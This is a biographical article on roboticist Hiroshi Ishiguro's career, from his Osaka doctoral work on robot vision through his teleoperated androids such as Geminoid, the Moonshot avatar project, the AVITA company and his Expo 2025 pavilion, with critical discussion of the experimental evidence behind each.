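# Hiroshi Ishiguro's career, from an Osaka doctorate to androids and Expo 2025

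## Education, academic posts and early work on robot vision

Hiroshi Ishiguro (石黒浩, born in 1963) is a Japanese roboticist at Osaka University. The public knows him for robots that look like particular people, including himself. Before building these, he worked on robot vision, the study of how a machine can work out its surroundings from camera images. His work moved from that fairly narrow engineering problem to using robots to study human beings.

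In Ishiguro's work, a humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape that still looks like a machine, whereas an android has skin, hair and a human face. "Geminoid" is his own word for an android that copies a living person and that an operator controls remotely, which engineers call teleoperation.

Since 1999 he has worked alongside his university posts at Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), a research company near Kyoto. ATR's interests extended beyond telecommunications well before he arrived. In *運動視と両眼立体視* ("Motion Vision and Binocular Stereo"), Ogata (1990) wrote about models of human-like sight at ATR's laboratories for hearing and vision in Seika, a town in Kyoto Prefecture.

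### Degrees and posts

Ishiguro earned a first degree at the University of Yamanashi in March 1986, a master's degree there in March 1988, and a doctorate at Osaka University in March 1991. These dates come from his entry in Osaka University's database of researchers, *Ishiguro Hiroshi*. He studied computer science at Yamanashi, according to the author note in Ishiguro and Yamamoto's *Acquiring omnidirectional range information*.

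The Osaka entry gives months for nearly all his posts but seldom a rank. The ranks for his university posts are on *ISHIGURO HIROSHI*, a page in the grants database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII). Most of his ATR titles come from two biographies. The Nobel Prize organisation published one for a 2025 event in Tokyo, and the other is the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Hiroshi Ishiguro*.

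| From | University post | Post at ATR |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Yamanashi, research associate | |
| April 1992 | Osaka, School of Engineering Science, research associate | |
| October 1994 | Kyoto, Graduate School of Engineering, associate professor | |
| April 1998 | Kyoto, Graduate School of Informatics, associate professor; also visiting scholar at the University of California, San Diego, March 1998 to March 1999 | Visiting researcher from October 1999 |
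| April 2000 | Wakayama, associate professor | Visiting researcher |
| April 2001 | Wakayama, professor | Visiting researcher |
| October 2002 | Osaka, Graduate School of Engineering, professor | Group leader |
| June 2009 | Osaka, Graduate School of Engineering Science, professor | Group leader; fellow, probably from April 2010; visiting director from January 2014 |
| April 2017 | Osaka, distinguished professor | Visiting director and fellow |

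Some profiles date the start of his Osaka professorship to April 2003, which is six months late. Osaka University dates it to October 2002, and NII lists him as a professor there in fiscal 2002, which ended in March 2003. The Nobel Prize biography places him at Kyoto only from 1998 to 2000, leaving out three and a half years in the engineering school, where he did much of the work described below. NII still lists him as a research associate at Osaka in fiscal 1995, after his move to Kyoto, presumably because some grant paperwork was out of date. Osaka University's record is therefore more reliable for the dates of his moves, and NII's for his ranks.

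His dates at ATR are less clear. The Nobel Prize biography lists him as group leader from 2002 to 2013, while the Michael Dukakis Institute says he led the Hiroshi Ishiguro Laboratory there from 2011. Both could be right, because Osaka University's list has one ATR entry ending in March 2011 and another beginning the next month. He may well have led a group throughout, under a new name from 2011. No biography dates the fellowship, so its date is inferred from a separate ATR entry that begins in April 2010 and overlaps the others.

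### A thesis about where to look

Osaka awarded Ishiguro his doctorate on 26 March 1991 for a thesis on the movement of a robot's camera, *移動ロボットの能動的視覚* ("Active Vision for Mobile Robots"). Ishiguro (1991) noted that robot builders of the day fixed the television camera to the body, so a robot with a narrow field of view saw only what it faced. He argued that the camera had to move independently of the robot, and that the right movement depended on the information the robot already had.

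A robot going down a corridor doesn't need to measure everything, because its surroundings are roughly predictable. It can keep its camera on one feature while driving past and build an accurate local map around that point. Ishiguro analysed the errors in such maps and merged the successive views with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements into one improving estimate. Most of his early papers, however, are about robots that have to look all the way round because they are entering an unknown room or searching for an object.

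Saburo Tsuji, a professor at Osaka, was chief examiner of Ishiguro's thesis. The thesis record lists the examiners but no supervisor, so it is not certain who formally supervised the work. Tsuji is the obvious candidate, since he also co-wrote the papers that present the same methods.

### Omnidirectional stereo

Ishiguro, Yamamoto and Tsuji (1990) first presented the method for looking all the way round in *Omni-Directional Stereo for Making Global Map*. Panoramas from a turning camera already existed, but Tsuji, Xu and colleagues (1991) pointed out in their *1991 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* that these contained no distances. A camera that turns about its own lens captures everything from a single point, which gives only directions. If the camera is mounted at the end of a short swinging arm, the lens travels along a circle and captures each object from many points in turn.

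The method keeps only two thin vertical strips, or slits, from every frame, one on each side of the centre. The left-hand strips, laid side by side, make one panorama, and the right-hand strips make another. An object crosses one slit before the arm points straight at it and the other slit afterwards, so it appears at a different angle in each panorama. The method uses this difference to calculate the object's distance.

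Chiba and Huang (2004), in *Stereoscopic Image Generation for Arbitrary Viewing Rotations*, describe the set-up more exactly. The camera's optical axis stayed perpendicular to the tangent of its circular path, which means that it pointed straight outward along the arm, and a computer-driven turntable supplied the angles. For that arrangement the distance follows from school trigonometry. Let R be the length of the arm and φ the angle between the optical axis and the line of sight through a slit. Let θ be the angle, measured at the centre of rotation, between the arm and the object at the moment when the object appears in the slit. The centre, the camera and the object form a triangle whose angles are θ at the centre, 180° − φ at the camera and therefore φ − θ at the object. By the law of sines, the distance D from the centre to the object is

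D = R sin φ / sin(φ − θ)

The object passes the slits when the arm is at an angle θ to either side of the direct line to the object, so the shift between the two panoramas is 2θ.

With an arm of 0.2 m and slits at φ = 20°, an object that appears in a slit at θ = 19° is about 3.9 m away. At 18.5° it is about 2.6 m away, and at 19.5° about 7.8 m. Because φ − θ shrinks towards zero as objects recede, the error in the estimated distance grows roughly with the square of the distance. An angular error of a tenth of a degree shifts the estimate by about 2.5 cm for an object 1 m away and about 40 cm for one at 3.9 m.

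Every line of sight through a slit just touches a circle around the centre, whose radius is R sin φ, or 6.8 cm in this example. The two panoramas are therefore equivalent to a pair of eyes less than 14 cm apart. That is a narrow base for judging distances to the far side of a room, but it has the same width in every direction.

A longer arm would help, but the robot has to carry it, so Tsuji and colleagues reported that finer image resolution was essential. They got it by turning an ordinary camera in very small steps, which let them locate edges to a few hundredths of a pixel in experiments. If one pixel covers a tenth of a degree, precision of that order would in principle cut the 40 cm error to between one and two centimetres, although wobble in the arm or a wrong match between the panoramas would add further errors.

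In *Omni-directional stereo*, Ishiguro, Yamamoto and Tsuji (1992) called the directions precise and the ranges coarse. They used the coarse map to plan further observations and did not rely on these distances for the finished map. *Reconstructing Structure of an Indoor Environment Using Active Omni-Directional Vision* (Ishiguro, Yamamoto and Tsuji, 1991) describes the whole procedure. At each stop the robot made a panorama with rough distances, which was enough to find free floor. It then drove to a neighbouring spot, made another panorama and compared the two, with the distance driven now serving as the base of the triangle. With stops 1 m apart, the tenth of a degree that caused a 40 cm error before causes an error of about 3 cm for an object off to the side. The robot drew a local map along each leg of its path, then fused the local maps into one map of the whole environment.

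The robot can compare two stops only if it knows their relative positions, and wheel slip makes those hard to measure accurately. Ishiguro and his co-authors had the robot use its panoramas to correct its course as it drove. In the thesis, he counted this among the main benefits of a camera that moves by itself, because the robot no longer needs to measure its own motion exactly, and moving and observing become partly separate problems. Objects straight ahead or behind remain hard to locate, since they lie in the same direction from both stops. *SweepNet* (2019), a paper on measuring depth with wide-angle cameras, describes the same kind of blind spot in a later system with two mirror-equipped cameras.

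The method was also slow, and the scene had to stay still while the arm rotated. SweepNet reviews later systems that also swing a camera on an arm, and attributes the difficulty of using them outside the laboratory to the long capture time and the arm itself. Chiba and Huang had this problem with their own rotating rig, which took about 5,000 pictures of a conference room; a change in the daylight from a window could spoil the result. Mirrors and fisheye lenses, which capture a very wide view at once, became the usual alternatives.

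The two-slit panorama was later used outside robotics. Chiba and Huang recount that Peleg and colleagues took up the idea in 1999, dropped the distance calculation and showed one panorama to each eye, so that a viewer could look around a photographed scene in depth. *Capturing high resolution stereoscopic panorama images*, a guide to making such pictures, credits Ishiguro and his co-authors with introducing the theory.

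### Distributed vision

In his thesis Ishiguro had freed the camera from the robot's heading. At Kyoto he took it off the robot altogether.

Ishiguro's *Distributed Vision System* (1997) proposed an infrastructure of networked "vision agents" to supply robots with information. Each agent is a camera in the surroundings together with the computing that interprets its images. *Mobile Robot Navigation by a Distributed Vision System* (Sogo, Kimoto and colleagues, 1999) was aimed at outdoor environments. Its agents monitor the scene, maintain models of it and exchange messages to assemble the information a robot needs.

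Sogo and colleagues built a prototype that used cameras placed in the environment to guide mobile robots, and found in experiments that it could navigate them. A robot approaching a street corner may see only a wall through its own camera, but a camera across the street can show both the robot and a bicycle coming from the other side, so the system can warn the robot before the two meet. When the robot leaves that camera's view, another camera has to take over, and the system must match the robot's identity and position between the two views. Much of the difficulty therefore shifts from the robot to coordinating the cameras.

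Ishiguro probably picked up the vocabulary of agents partly from Toru Ishida's group at Kyoto. Ishida Laboratory's *Publications in 1997* lists his papers among the group's, and NII records that he took part in Ishida's project on software for many cooperating agents from 1994 to 1996.

The robot in the 1991 thesis could enter an unfamiliar room and map it unaided, whereas a robot that relies on distributed vision can go only where somebody has installed cameras. However, the distributed system can watch a place continuously, including the parts a robot has not reached yet. Ishiguro continued to pursue the idea after he left Kyoto. NII lists grants in his name for robot systems "integrated with environments" from 2001 to 2003 and for robots integrated with sensor networks from 2004 to 2007.

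### Towards robots that deal with people

Ishiguro's interests in robot vision and in human interaction overlapped for more than a decade, though the balance between them shifted. NII lists a grant in fiscal 1994, before any of his grants on distributed vision, for autonomous robots that can communicate with people. In 2001, at Wakayama, he received a grant for understanding interaction by measuring brain responses and for developing androids. His work at ATR seems to have contributed to the shift. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, he went there in 1999 to develop interactive humanoids such as Robovie.

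When Ishiguro presented a new android in July 2005, he said that he had developed many robots before and had soon realised how much their appearance mattered, because a human-like appearance gives a robot a strong feeling of presence (*sonzaikan* in Japanese), the sense that someone is there. This explains why he gave his robots human faces, but not why, as a specialist in robot vision in 1994, he already wanted a machine that could communicate with people.

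## Conversational robots and androids at ATR and Osaka

Ishiguro gave part of the reason in an interview for Scientific American's *Android Science*, published in May 2006. He called robots "information media" and said that their main future role would be to interact naturally with people. A robot that can only navigate corridors can do little of this. From about 2000, he and his colleagues built a series of machines to find out what natural interaction requires. The machines looked increasingly human until Telenoid, which dropped most of that likeness.

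### Robovie

Robovie, ATR's humanoid robot for everyday interaction, dates from about 2000. It stood about 1.2 m tall and rolled on wheels, with two arms, a head with camera eyes, and a 360-degree camera above the head. Its builders wanted to know whether people would treat a robot that was clearly not human as a partner, and whether they would still do so after the first few days.

For *Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children*, Kanda, Hirano and colleagues (2004) placed two Robovies in a Japanese primary school for 18 days, near the classrooms of 119 first-year and 109 sixth-year pupils. The pupils wore wireless tags so that the robots could tell them apart. The robots spoke only English, and could say about 300 sentences and recognise about 50 words. The children took a short English test at the start, after one week and after two. They crowded round the robots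 in the first week but came much less in the second. Those who kept coming in the second week improved more, even after the researchers allowed for their first scores. But the pupils chose how long to spend with the robots, so the trial couldn't show whether the robots caused the improvement or whether children who liked English both practised more and visited more often.

Robovie also had trouble understanding speech, so later experimenters often had a hidden person do this for it. Sakamoto (2008) used this method with Robovie II in *A Study on Interaction Design for Humanoid Robots as a Communication Medium*. Participants gave the robot directions and felt more comfortable with it when it moved its body in time with theirs.

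### Repliee and android science

A robot like Robovie is seriously flawed as an instrument for studying people because, if someone backs away from it, the experimenter can't tell whether its gestures or its mechanical face caused the reaction. In *Geminoid*, Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita (2007) call this the appearance versus behaviour problem. They propose to solve it with a robot that looks so much like a person that its appearance no longer dominates people's reactions.

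Ishiguro calls the programme that followed android science. Engineers use findings about people from psychology and neuroscience to make an android more humanlike. Psychologists in turn use the android to test ideas about people, since they can, for example, stop it blinking without changing anything else. Much of the interest is in the difference between conscious and unconscious recognition, because someone may know that the figure opposite is an android and still respond to it as a human being. For example, Scientific American reported that people who paused to think during a conversation looked away from the android, as they did from a human partner. Ishiguro's group suggested that these glances could serve as a measure of human likeness.

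The first android, Repliee R1, was a cast of Ishiguro's four-year-old daughter. A child's body had too little room for the actuators, the devices that move the joints and skin, and R1 moved jerkily. Ishiguro therefore turned to adult models and worked with the Tokyo firm Kokoro, which also sold its own androids under the name Actroid.

*Building artificial humans to understand humans* (Ishiguro and Nishio, 2007) describes how the android's skin was made. The makers took moulds of a real person with dental impression material, cast plaster parts from them and joined the parts into a whole figure. Because flesh loses its shape under a mould, sculptors then reworked the figure in clay to restore the detail. The silicone skin was 5 mm thick and lost its flexibility after a year or two. The makers never got the eyes to look properly wet.

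Repliee Q1expo, a copy of the television newsreader Ayako Fujii, appeared at the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi. Compressed air drove the 42 actuators in its upper body. Air-driven joints are almost silent and give way when somebody pushes them, but they need a compressor the size of a refrigerator, so the android could not walk. Most of its sensors were also outside its body. Cameras, microphones and floor sensors in the room tracked people nearby, much as the cameras in Ishiguro's distributed vision system had tracked robots.

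### The two-second test

Looking human, moving like a human and being taken for a human are separate achievements. Looking human depends on shape and surface, and Ishiguro and Nishio thought the details of their android's skin already passed for real in photographs. Moving like a human includes the small movements people make while sitting still, such as breathing, blinking and shifting the head. Whether people take the android for a human also depends on how long they look and what else they have to attend to.

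Ishiguro tested how movement affected whether people recognised the android Repliee as a robot. A curtain opened for two seconds, and participants had to name the colour of a cloth behind it. They did not know that Repliee was sitting there as well. According to Scientific American, 70% realised they had seen a robot when Repliee kept still, compared with 30% when it made small movements.

The magazine didn't give the number of participants, and the result means little without it. If ten people saw each version, seven would have spotted the still android and three the moving one. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. With twenty people per version, it would occur about one time in forty.

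In *Composition and Evaluation of the Humanlike Motions of an Android* (2006), Noma, Saiwaki and colleagues ran a more careful version of the experiment with the next model, Repliee Q2. Each participant saw the still android, the moving android or a seated person for one or two seconds and then said whether it was human. Participants called the real person human most often, the moving android less often and the still android least often. The difference between the moving and the still android was statistically significant when participants had two seconds to look. The team also compared the movements one by one and found that eyelid movements contributed most to human likeness.

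These experiments show that movement matters when people see an android briefly, but participants didn't have to sit with it or talk to it. Ishiguro told Scientific American that an android could confuse people for ten seconds but not for a whole day. In a longer encounter, movement may even make it easier to tell that the android is a robot. In *Conversations with Andrea*, Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) recount a field study in a café in Linz, Austria, where one of Ishiguro's later androids became easier to recognise as a robot the more eye contact it made.

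### Geminoid HI-1

No program of the time could keep up a long conversation, so Ishiguro had a person speak through the android. Geminoid HI-1, which ATR presented in July 2006, is a copy of Ishiguro himself. It was meant for studying what makes someone seem present and what makes them seem to be a particular individual, in this case Ishiguro. Experimenters can change who speaks through the same body, or keep the speaker and remove one kind of signal at a time.

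HI-1 always sits. It has 50 actuators: 13 in the face, 15 in the torso and 22 in the arms and legs. No operator could control all of these by hand while holding a conversation, so the system automates most of the movement.

1. The operator watches the robot and its surroundings on two monitors and hears the question through headphones.
2. The operator clicks to turn the robot towards the visitor. In Sakamoto's system the robot is always in one of five states (idle, speaking, listening, looking right or looking left) and repeats the movements for that state until the operator chooses another. A gesture such as a bow takes a separate click, after which the robot returns to its earlier state.
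3. The operator answers. A microphone picks up the voice, and an infrared system follows four markers around the operator's mouth. The robot's face is too slow and has too few actuators to copy these movements directly, so the software converts them with rules based on Ishiguro's own lip movements.
4. A server holds the voice back slightly so that it coincides with the robot's lips.
5. All the while, the server adds breathing, blinking and other small movements, with one pattern for speaking and another for listening.

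The first geminoid followed its operator's voice and lip movements, but its head moved only by program or mouse click. Ishiguro and Dalla Libera (2018), in *Geminoid Studies*, describe later software that generates lip movements from the sound of the voice, and nods and head tilts from the course of the conversation.

When a visitor poked HI-1's face while Ishiguro was operating the robot, he felt strongly that someone had poked him, although the system sent back only pictures and sound. He also noticed that he was limiting his own movements to those the robot could make. These impressions are weak evidence because they came from one man operating a copy of himself, but they led to a series of experiments. Ishiguro and Dalla Libera report that operators can come to feel the robot's body as their own if they intend to move it and see it move, even without any sense of touch.

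### Android, video or loudspeaker

Sakamoto uses "remote presence" to mean the strong feeling that someone is here when that person is actually somewhere else. In *Representing Personal Presence with a Teleoperated Android*, Nishio, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) define a narrower term, "personal presence", as the sense of being with a certain individual. An android might convey that somebody is in the room without conveying who it is.

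Sakamoto, Kanda and colleagues (2007) tested the broader kind in *Android as a telecommunication medium with a human-like presence*, and Sakamoto's thesis describes what is evidently the same experiment in detail. Thirty-four university students, in pairs, held three short discussions with an operator elsewhere. The operator spoke through HI-1 in one discussion, over a video link in another and through a loudspeaker alone in the third, and the order varied between pairs. The operator supplied topics and answered questions but otherwise left the talking to the students. After each discussion, the students rated the operator on scales from 1 to 7.

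| Rating | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Presence | Android above video, video above loudspeaker |
| Human likeness | Android and video above loudspeaker |
| Naturalness | None |
| Responsiveness | Android and video above loudspeaker |
| Eye contact | Android and video above loudspeaker |
| Uncanniness | Android above both |

The result for presence is clear, but the comparison put video at a disadvantage. To match the android's limited movements, the operators on screen did not laugh or move their heads freely, as real callers would. The experiment also included no discussion with the operator in the room, so it does not show how close the android came to a real visitor. The discussions lasted only a few minutes, and the students rated each medium after a single trial. Sakamoto himself doubted whether the questionnaire was a valid measure of presence.

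More important for a geminoid, neither of the two operators was Ishiguro. The students felt that somebody was there, but the experiment could not show that they felt the presence of a particular person.

Nishio and colleagues studied personal presence within Ishiguro's family, where it should be strongest. Ishiguro's daughter, by then ten, and a four-year-old boy who did not know him each talked twice with Ishiguro and twice with HI-1 while he operated it. In his first task with the android, the boy said about 1% as much as it did, but in the same task with Ishiguro in person, he said more than Ishiguro did. By the second meeting, this difference had almost disappeared. The daughter seemed to notice that her father was controlling the robot remotely. She found its features and strange movements scary, and Nishio and colleagues concluded that it had not fully conveyed his presence.

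After his first test session with Ishiguro in person, the boy insisted that the man was a robot, though a living and breathing one. The researchers had asked Ishiguro to move as little as HI-1 did. The test involved only two children, one of whom had just met the android, so it proves nothing in general. But it fits the curtain test, since a real human face did not make up for the wrong movements.

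### Telenoid and Erica

HI-1 copies one man in many respects, and it is hard to tell which of them matter. In a grant summary on the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) website, Ishiguro's project team noted that a robot did not need to be perfectly humanlike to project presence. The team expected to identify the essential factors and then design minimal robots around them.

The result was Telenoid, a 2010 robot with soft vinyl skin and only the bare outline of a human body, so that users can imagine anyone they like in it. According to Ishiguro Lab's *Telenoid*, a remote operator needs only a laptop and a headset with sensors to transmit voice and movement, and the person at the other end can hug the robot while talking. In *From Teleoperated Androids to Cellphones as Surrogates*, a 2011 talk, Ishiguro said that people adapted easily to Telenoid and that his team was already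 working on a version the size of a mobile phone, Elfoid.

The laboratory believes that Telenoid has the minimum number of channels that human communication needs. One successful robot can't prove this design hypothesis. To prove it, somebody would have to remove the remaining features one at a time and find that users no longer felt another person's presence. Older people in care facilities, including people with dementia, took to Telenoid quickly, which at least suggests that a robot doesn't need to copy a particular face in detail to get a warm response.

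Erica (2015) was built to converse without an operator, returning to the problem that teleoperation had avoided. The android has a detailed human face but is not a copy of a living person. One of its tasks was to listen attentively, which it did by repeating part of what a speaker said, asking a further question about a key word or offering a short reaction. Kawahara, Inoue and Lala (2021) reported in *Intelligent Conversational Android ERICA Applied to Attentive Listening and Job Interview* that 40 older people each talked to it for five to seven minutes without the conversation breaking down. This is a real advance on Robovie's 50 words, although a listener can keep a conversation going for several minutes with much less understanding than a partner who has to contribute ideas.

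Large language models have since removed much of that limit. Andrea, an android that Heisler and Becker-Asano put in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany in 2023, used ChatGPT to answer whatever visitors asked. Andrea spoke only English, and visitors most often asked for more languages. Their second most common request was for faster replies, since Andrea typically took 5.4 seconds to say the first word.

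### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori had proposed that people like a machine more as it becomes more humanlike, but only up to a point. Just short of full likeness, their affinity drops sharply into revulsion, and it recovers only when the likeness is almost complete. He called this drop the uncanny valley and held that movement deepens it. He therefore advised designers to stop at the first peak, with a robot that has a human form but is clearly a machine. Robovie fit this advice, but Repliee went against it.

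Ishiguro has replied in two ways. First, he and Dalla Libera argue that decades of research have produced no clear proof of Mori's hypothesis. They point out that most of the studies used photographs or videos, whereas Mori wrote about people dealing with an actual object. Second, Nishio, Ishiguro and Hagita report that most visitors who met HI-1 at first thought a person was waiting for them, grew nervous when they saw that it was a robot, and forgot their unease soon after they began to talk. If that is right, the valley is a stage in an encounter that people can get past by talking.

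His own group's results were less favorable. Although the students in Sakamoto's experiment did talk through HI-1, they found it more uncanny than video or a loudspeaker. They rated it no less human than the person on the screen, and some wrote that they could not tell whether they were looking at a human or a robot. The operator on the screen did not have the android's face, so Sakamoto could not determine how much of the effect came from the android's appearance. Heisler and Becker-Asano also cite a study at a festival in Linz, where 37.5% of visitors to a teleoperated HI-1 reported an uncanny feeling and 29% said they had enjoyed the conversation.

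Two recent studies from Stuttgart Media University tested androids in public without an operator. At the museum, Heisler and Becker-Asano interviewed 44 people over six days. Nine said Andrea had looked real at first. Of the 14 who did not talk to it, five said an uncanny feeling was one reason. For *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (2026), Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano then set up Kim, an android head, in a tourist office, a building authority and a library in Stuttgart. In 49 questionnaires, five people called Kim uncanny, seven called it funny, nice or innovative, and ten complained about slow replies.

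About one person in ten in each study complained of uncanniness, far fewer than at the festival. The true share is probably higher, because neither study asked directly about uncanny feelings and people repelled by an android are less likely to stop and answer questions about it. The group is also not entirely independent of Ishiguro's, since Becker-Asano was the lead author of the festival study. Even so, the results count against a strong reading of Mori's advice, because most respondents were curious about these androids and thought them fairly useful.

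They don't refute the curve itself. To do that, researchers would need to show the same public robots ranging from plainly mechanical to nearly human, and Heisler and colleagues propose a less humanlike robot as their next step. To test Ishiguro's claim about conversation, the same people would have to rate their unease before and after they talk. The five visitors who avoided Andrea because it felt uncanny never had the conversation that Ishiguro says would have put them at ease.

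## Avatars, the Expo 2025 pavilion and current roles

Since 2020 Ishiguro has paid more attention to the operator than he did in the HI-1 experiments, which were mostly about the visitor. His projects now focus on people who could do a job through a machine but can't easily get to a workplace because of disability, age, distance or small children.

A geminoid is poorly suited to them because it has one person's face and needs its operator's full attention. In his slides for *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society where Everyone can Perform Active Roles*, Ishiguro lists Geminoid and Telenoid in a series that begins with a teleoperated robot from 1999. He and Mohan Trivedi used the phrase "robotic avatars" in the title of their paper on that robot, seven years before HI-1.

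The avatars he works on now do not have to look like their operators or be robots. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, or JST (2022), uses the term "cybernetic avatar" for robots and 3D images that act as a person's proxy, and for technology that extends a person's physical or mental abilities. This broad definition covers HI-6 (a later geminoid of Ishiguro), an android copy of the politician Taro Kono, and a cartoon character on a screen beside a shop till, so a result for one of these may mean little for another.

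### The Moonshot project

Ishiguro manages a project on cybernetic avatars in Moonshot, the Japanese government's research programme with goals for 2050. The project is part of Goal 1, to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time, and JST funds it under grant JPMJMS2011. Ishiguro's laboratory announced its start on 1 December 2020. JST's project page, *The Realization of an Avatar-Symbiotic Society where Everyone Can Perform Active Roles*, lists 34 researchers, whose work ranges from speech recognition to ethics.

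The project promised that in 2025 older people, disabled people and people at home with a family would be able to work through avatars in an open place such as the Expo. By 2030, doctors, carers, lawyers and teachers are each supposed to use several avatars to help people in many places. The original target for Goal 1 as a whole was stricter. According to the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1*, by 2030 one person should be able to operate more than ten avatars on a task as fast and as accurately as one avatar.

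ATR's *The Ishiguro Project* describes work on using a large language model to let one operator control several avatars. Nobody can hold ten conversations at once, so software has to do most of the talking and call the operator when it gets stuck. Suppose each robot needs its operator 5% of the time, independently of the others. With ten robots, two or more will need the operator at the same moment about 9% of the time. This rises to about 26% if each robot needs help 10% of the time, or if there are twenty robots that each need help 5% of the time. The number of robots per operator is therefore of little use without knowing how often each robot needs help.

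The team has tried this in public. In a March 2026 review of the Goal 1 programme's first five years, *目標１ … 戦略推進会議* ("Goal 1 Strategy Promotion Meeting"), programme director Norihiro Hagita (2026) describes a demonstration at City Centre Deira, a shopping centre in Dubai, where one operator ran ten robots. The team's trials used up to twenty robots per operator. Hagita also reports that avatars helped to sell goods in a Dubai trial with operators from more than one country, but he doesn't give the size of the effect. Nor does he compare ten robots with one for speed or accuracy, as the target required.

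Hagita's review gives the project an S, the highest grade any project received, and recommends speeding it up. Only one of the other six projects in Goal 1 got both. The grade is not entirely an outside judgment, because Hagita was one of the 13 project evaluators, co-authored the 2007 *Geminoid* paper, and has a laboratory at ATR named after him.

The government has since extended Goal 1 for five more years and set new targets. ATR's fortieth-anniversary history gives December 2025 as the start of the second phase of Ishiguro's project. The target for 2030 is now for several people to operate ten or more avatars or robots on several tasks. It drops the earlier condition about speed and accuracy and no longer requires a single operator, so, read literally, ten people operating ten robots would meet it.

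The second phase is harder in another respect, because it moves from talk to physical work, especially in factories. Hagita gives the example of a semiconductor or food plant where workers spend more than half an hour getting in and out. A robot that stays inside would save them that time, but it would need hands good enough for the job. Few of Ishiguro's earlier robots had to handle anything. Hagita says about 35% of Goal 1's money will go to work shared between projects, but he gives no budget for Ishiguro's own project.

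### AVITA

Ishiguro founded AVITA in June 2021 to sell avatar services, and he is its president and chief executive. ATR is a shareholder. The company's main product, AVACOM, dates from 2022 and puts an animated character on a website or on a screen in a shop or station. Software answers the easy questions and passes the others to a human operator, who can cover several sites from one place. In 2023 AVITA added a service that trains staff through role play with an AI character.

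AVITA (2026) described its customers to a committee of Japan's industry ministry in February 2026. At the convenience-store chain Lawson, operators help shoppers use the till. The railway company Keio serves several stations from one base. Naha Airport uses an avatar at its information counter, partly to deal with foreign languages. An avatar reads picture books to children in an "avatar nursery" at a JR East station.

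At that time AVITA had raised ¥1.89 billion, all of it from operating companies, and had 140 staff, including temporary and contract workers. It also had branches in Dubai and South Korea. ATR counts several hundred installations and says AVITA is aiming for a stock-market listing. These figures come from AVITA and one of its shareholders, and do not include revenue or the number of customers who kept the service after a trial.

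AVITA's success so far owes little to androids. An AVACOM character is a picture on a screen, so it lacks the stronger presence that HI-1 had compared with video. That may not matter in a shop, where a customer who can't work the till mostly wants an answer.

### The Future of Life pavilion

Ishiguro was one of eight theme project producers at Expo 2025, each with a signature pavilion near the centre of the site. The others included the media artist Yoichi Ochiai, the biologist Shin-Ichi Fukuoka and the film director Naomi Kawase. Ishiguro decided what to ask visitors to his pavilion, Future of Life (いのちの未来), and how to ask it. Ishimoto Architectural & Engineering Firm designed the building, and ATR's researchers made the exhibits.

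*FUTURE OF LIFE いのちの未来（石黒館）* (2025), in the building-research journal GBRC, describes the pavilion as a two-storey steel building of about 2,014 m² with water running down its black outer walls. For Ishiguro, water connects inorganic androids with organic humans. The pavilion's theme was "expanding life", and Ishiguro told the magazine *Discover Japan* that humans expand life through science and technology.

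The exhibition had three zones. The first covered the history of people giving life to objects, the second showed how people might live with advanced technology in 50 years, and the third showed what humans might have become in 1,000 years. In Ishiguro's story, there is by then no difference between an android and a human of flesh and blood. Momo, an android completely covered in silicone skin, represented these "millennium humans".

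Ishiguro said in a talk in Osaka on 1 March 2026 that visitors responded most to a story about a grandmother and her granddaughter. The story raises the question of whether to remain in the world as an android after death, which his team also asked people in a survey. According to The University of Osaka's *UOsaka Expo Talk Event Final* (2026), he added that more people might say yes if a granddaughter wished it.

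Someone who would not want an android of themselves for their own sake might still agree to leave one for a person who would miss them. But the android would then have to satisfy the person who knew the original best. HI-1 had not won over Ishiguro's daughter even when he spoke through it, and an android of a dead grandmother would have to speak without her operating it.

About 640,000 people visited the pavilion, according to ATR, or roughly one in 45 of the 29 million visits to the Expo. Hagita counts more than 18,000 shows over 184 days, which works out to about 98 shows a day with some 35 people at each on average. Ishiguro's colleagues at ATR report that mobile avatars guided visitors on all 184 days and that the system behind them ran for 12 hours a day. On several days between June and September, Ishiguro's team also let up to 1,000 online visitors at a time tour the pavilion through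 a robot's eyes.

These numbers show that the system was reliable and that people wanted to see it. They are weaker evidence that the public accepts avatars, because visitors had chosen to come. Ishiguro has said that many visitors praised the pavilion highly, and the museum that later showed it in Tokyo called it acclaimed, but both had an interest in its reputation.

### Yui

One android from the pavilion is much better documented. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues, June 2026) describes a robot 1.2 m tall that an operator controls by wearing a headset. Ishiguro is not an author, but the paper is not independent of him. It acknowledges his support, his Moonshot grant paid for the research, and the senior author, Yoshihiro Nakata, is a member of his project. Some of the work was done under an agreement with A-Lab, an android maker that is now part of AVITA.

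Yui has 55 degrees of freedom (separate ways to move), including 15 in the face, three in the eyes and ten in the fingers. The headset tracks the operator's face, gaze, head, arms and hands, and Yui copies their movements, whereas HI-1 needed mouse clicks. Yui also runs on electric motors instead of compressed air.

Two Yui units took turns saying goodbye to visitors near the pavilion's exit. Together they ran for about 1,131 hours on 113 days, or 61% of the Expo's 184 days. Rain stopped the display on some days because the exhibition area was open to the outdoors. Motors and other parts also failed, and the worst breakdowns halted the display for several days at a time. The batteries eventually stopped lasting a full day, so the team switched to external power for the last two weeks.

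For most of those hours, Yui had no operator and played back speech and movements that researchers had recorded in advance. They operated it live only for special guests or the press, or when an operator was free, because they couldn't keep up live operation for eleven hours a day over six months. The 1,131 hours are therefore good evidence that the machine can last, with repairs, but not that people can operate it all day.

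The user ratings come from a separate event in Kanazawa, where members of the public talked through Yui for about two minutes. Shinkawa and colleagues analysed answers from 52 operators and from 49 people who talked to the android. (They give the total as 108, but it should be 101.)

| Question | Operators, positive | People facing Yui, positive |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a video call? | 55.8% | 69.4% |
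| Felt the other person was in the same place? | 69.2% | 87.8% |
| Would use such an avatar? | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Did Yui seem human-like? | not asked | 91.8% |
| Could you control it as intended? | 73.1% | not asked |

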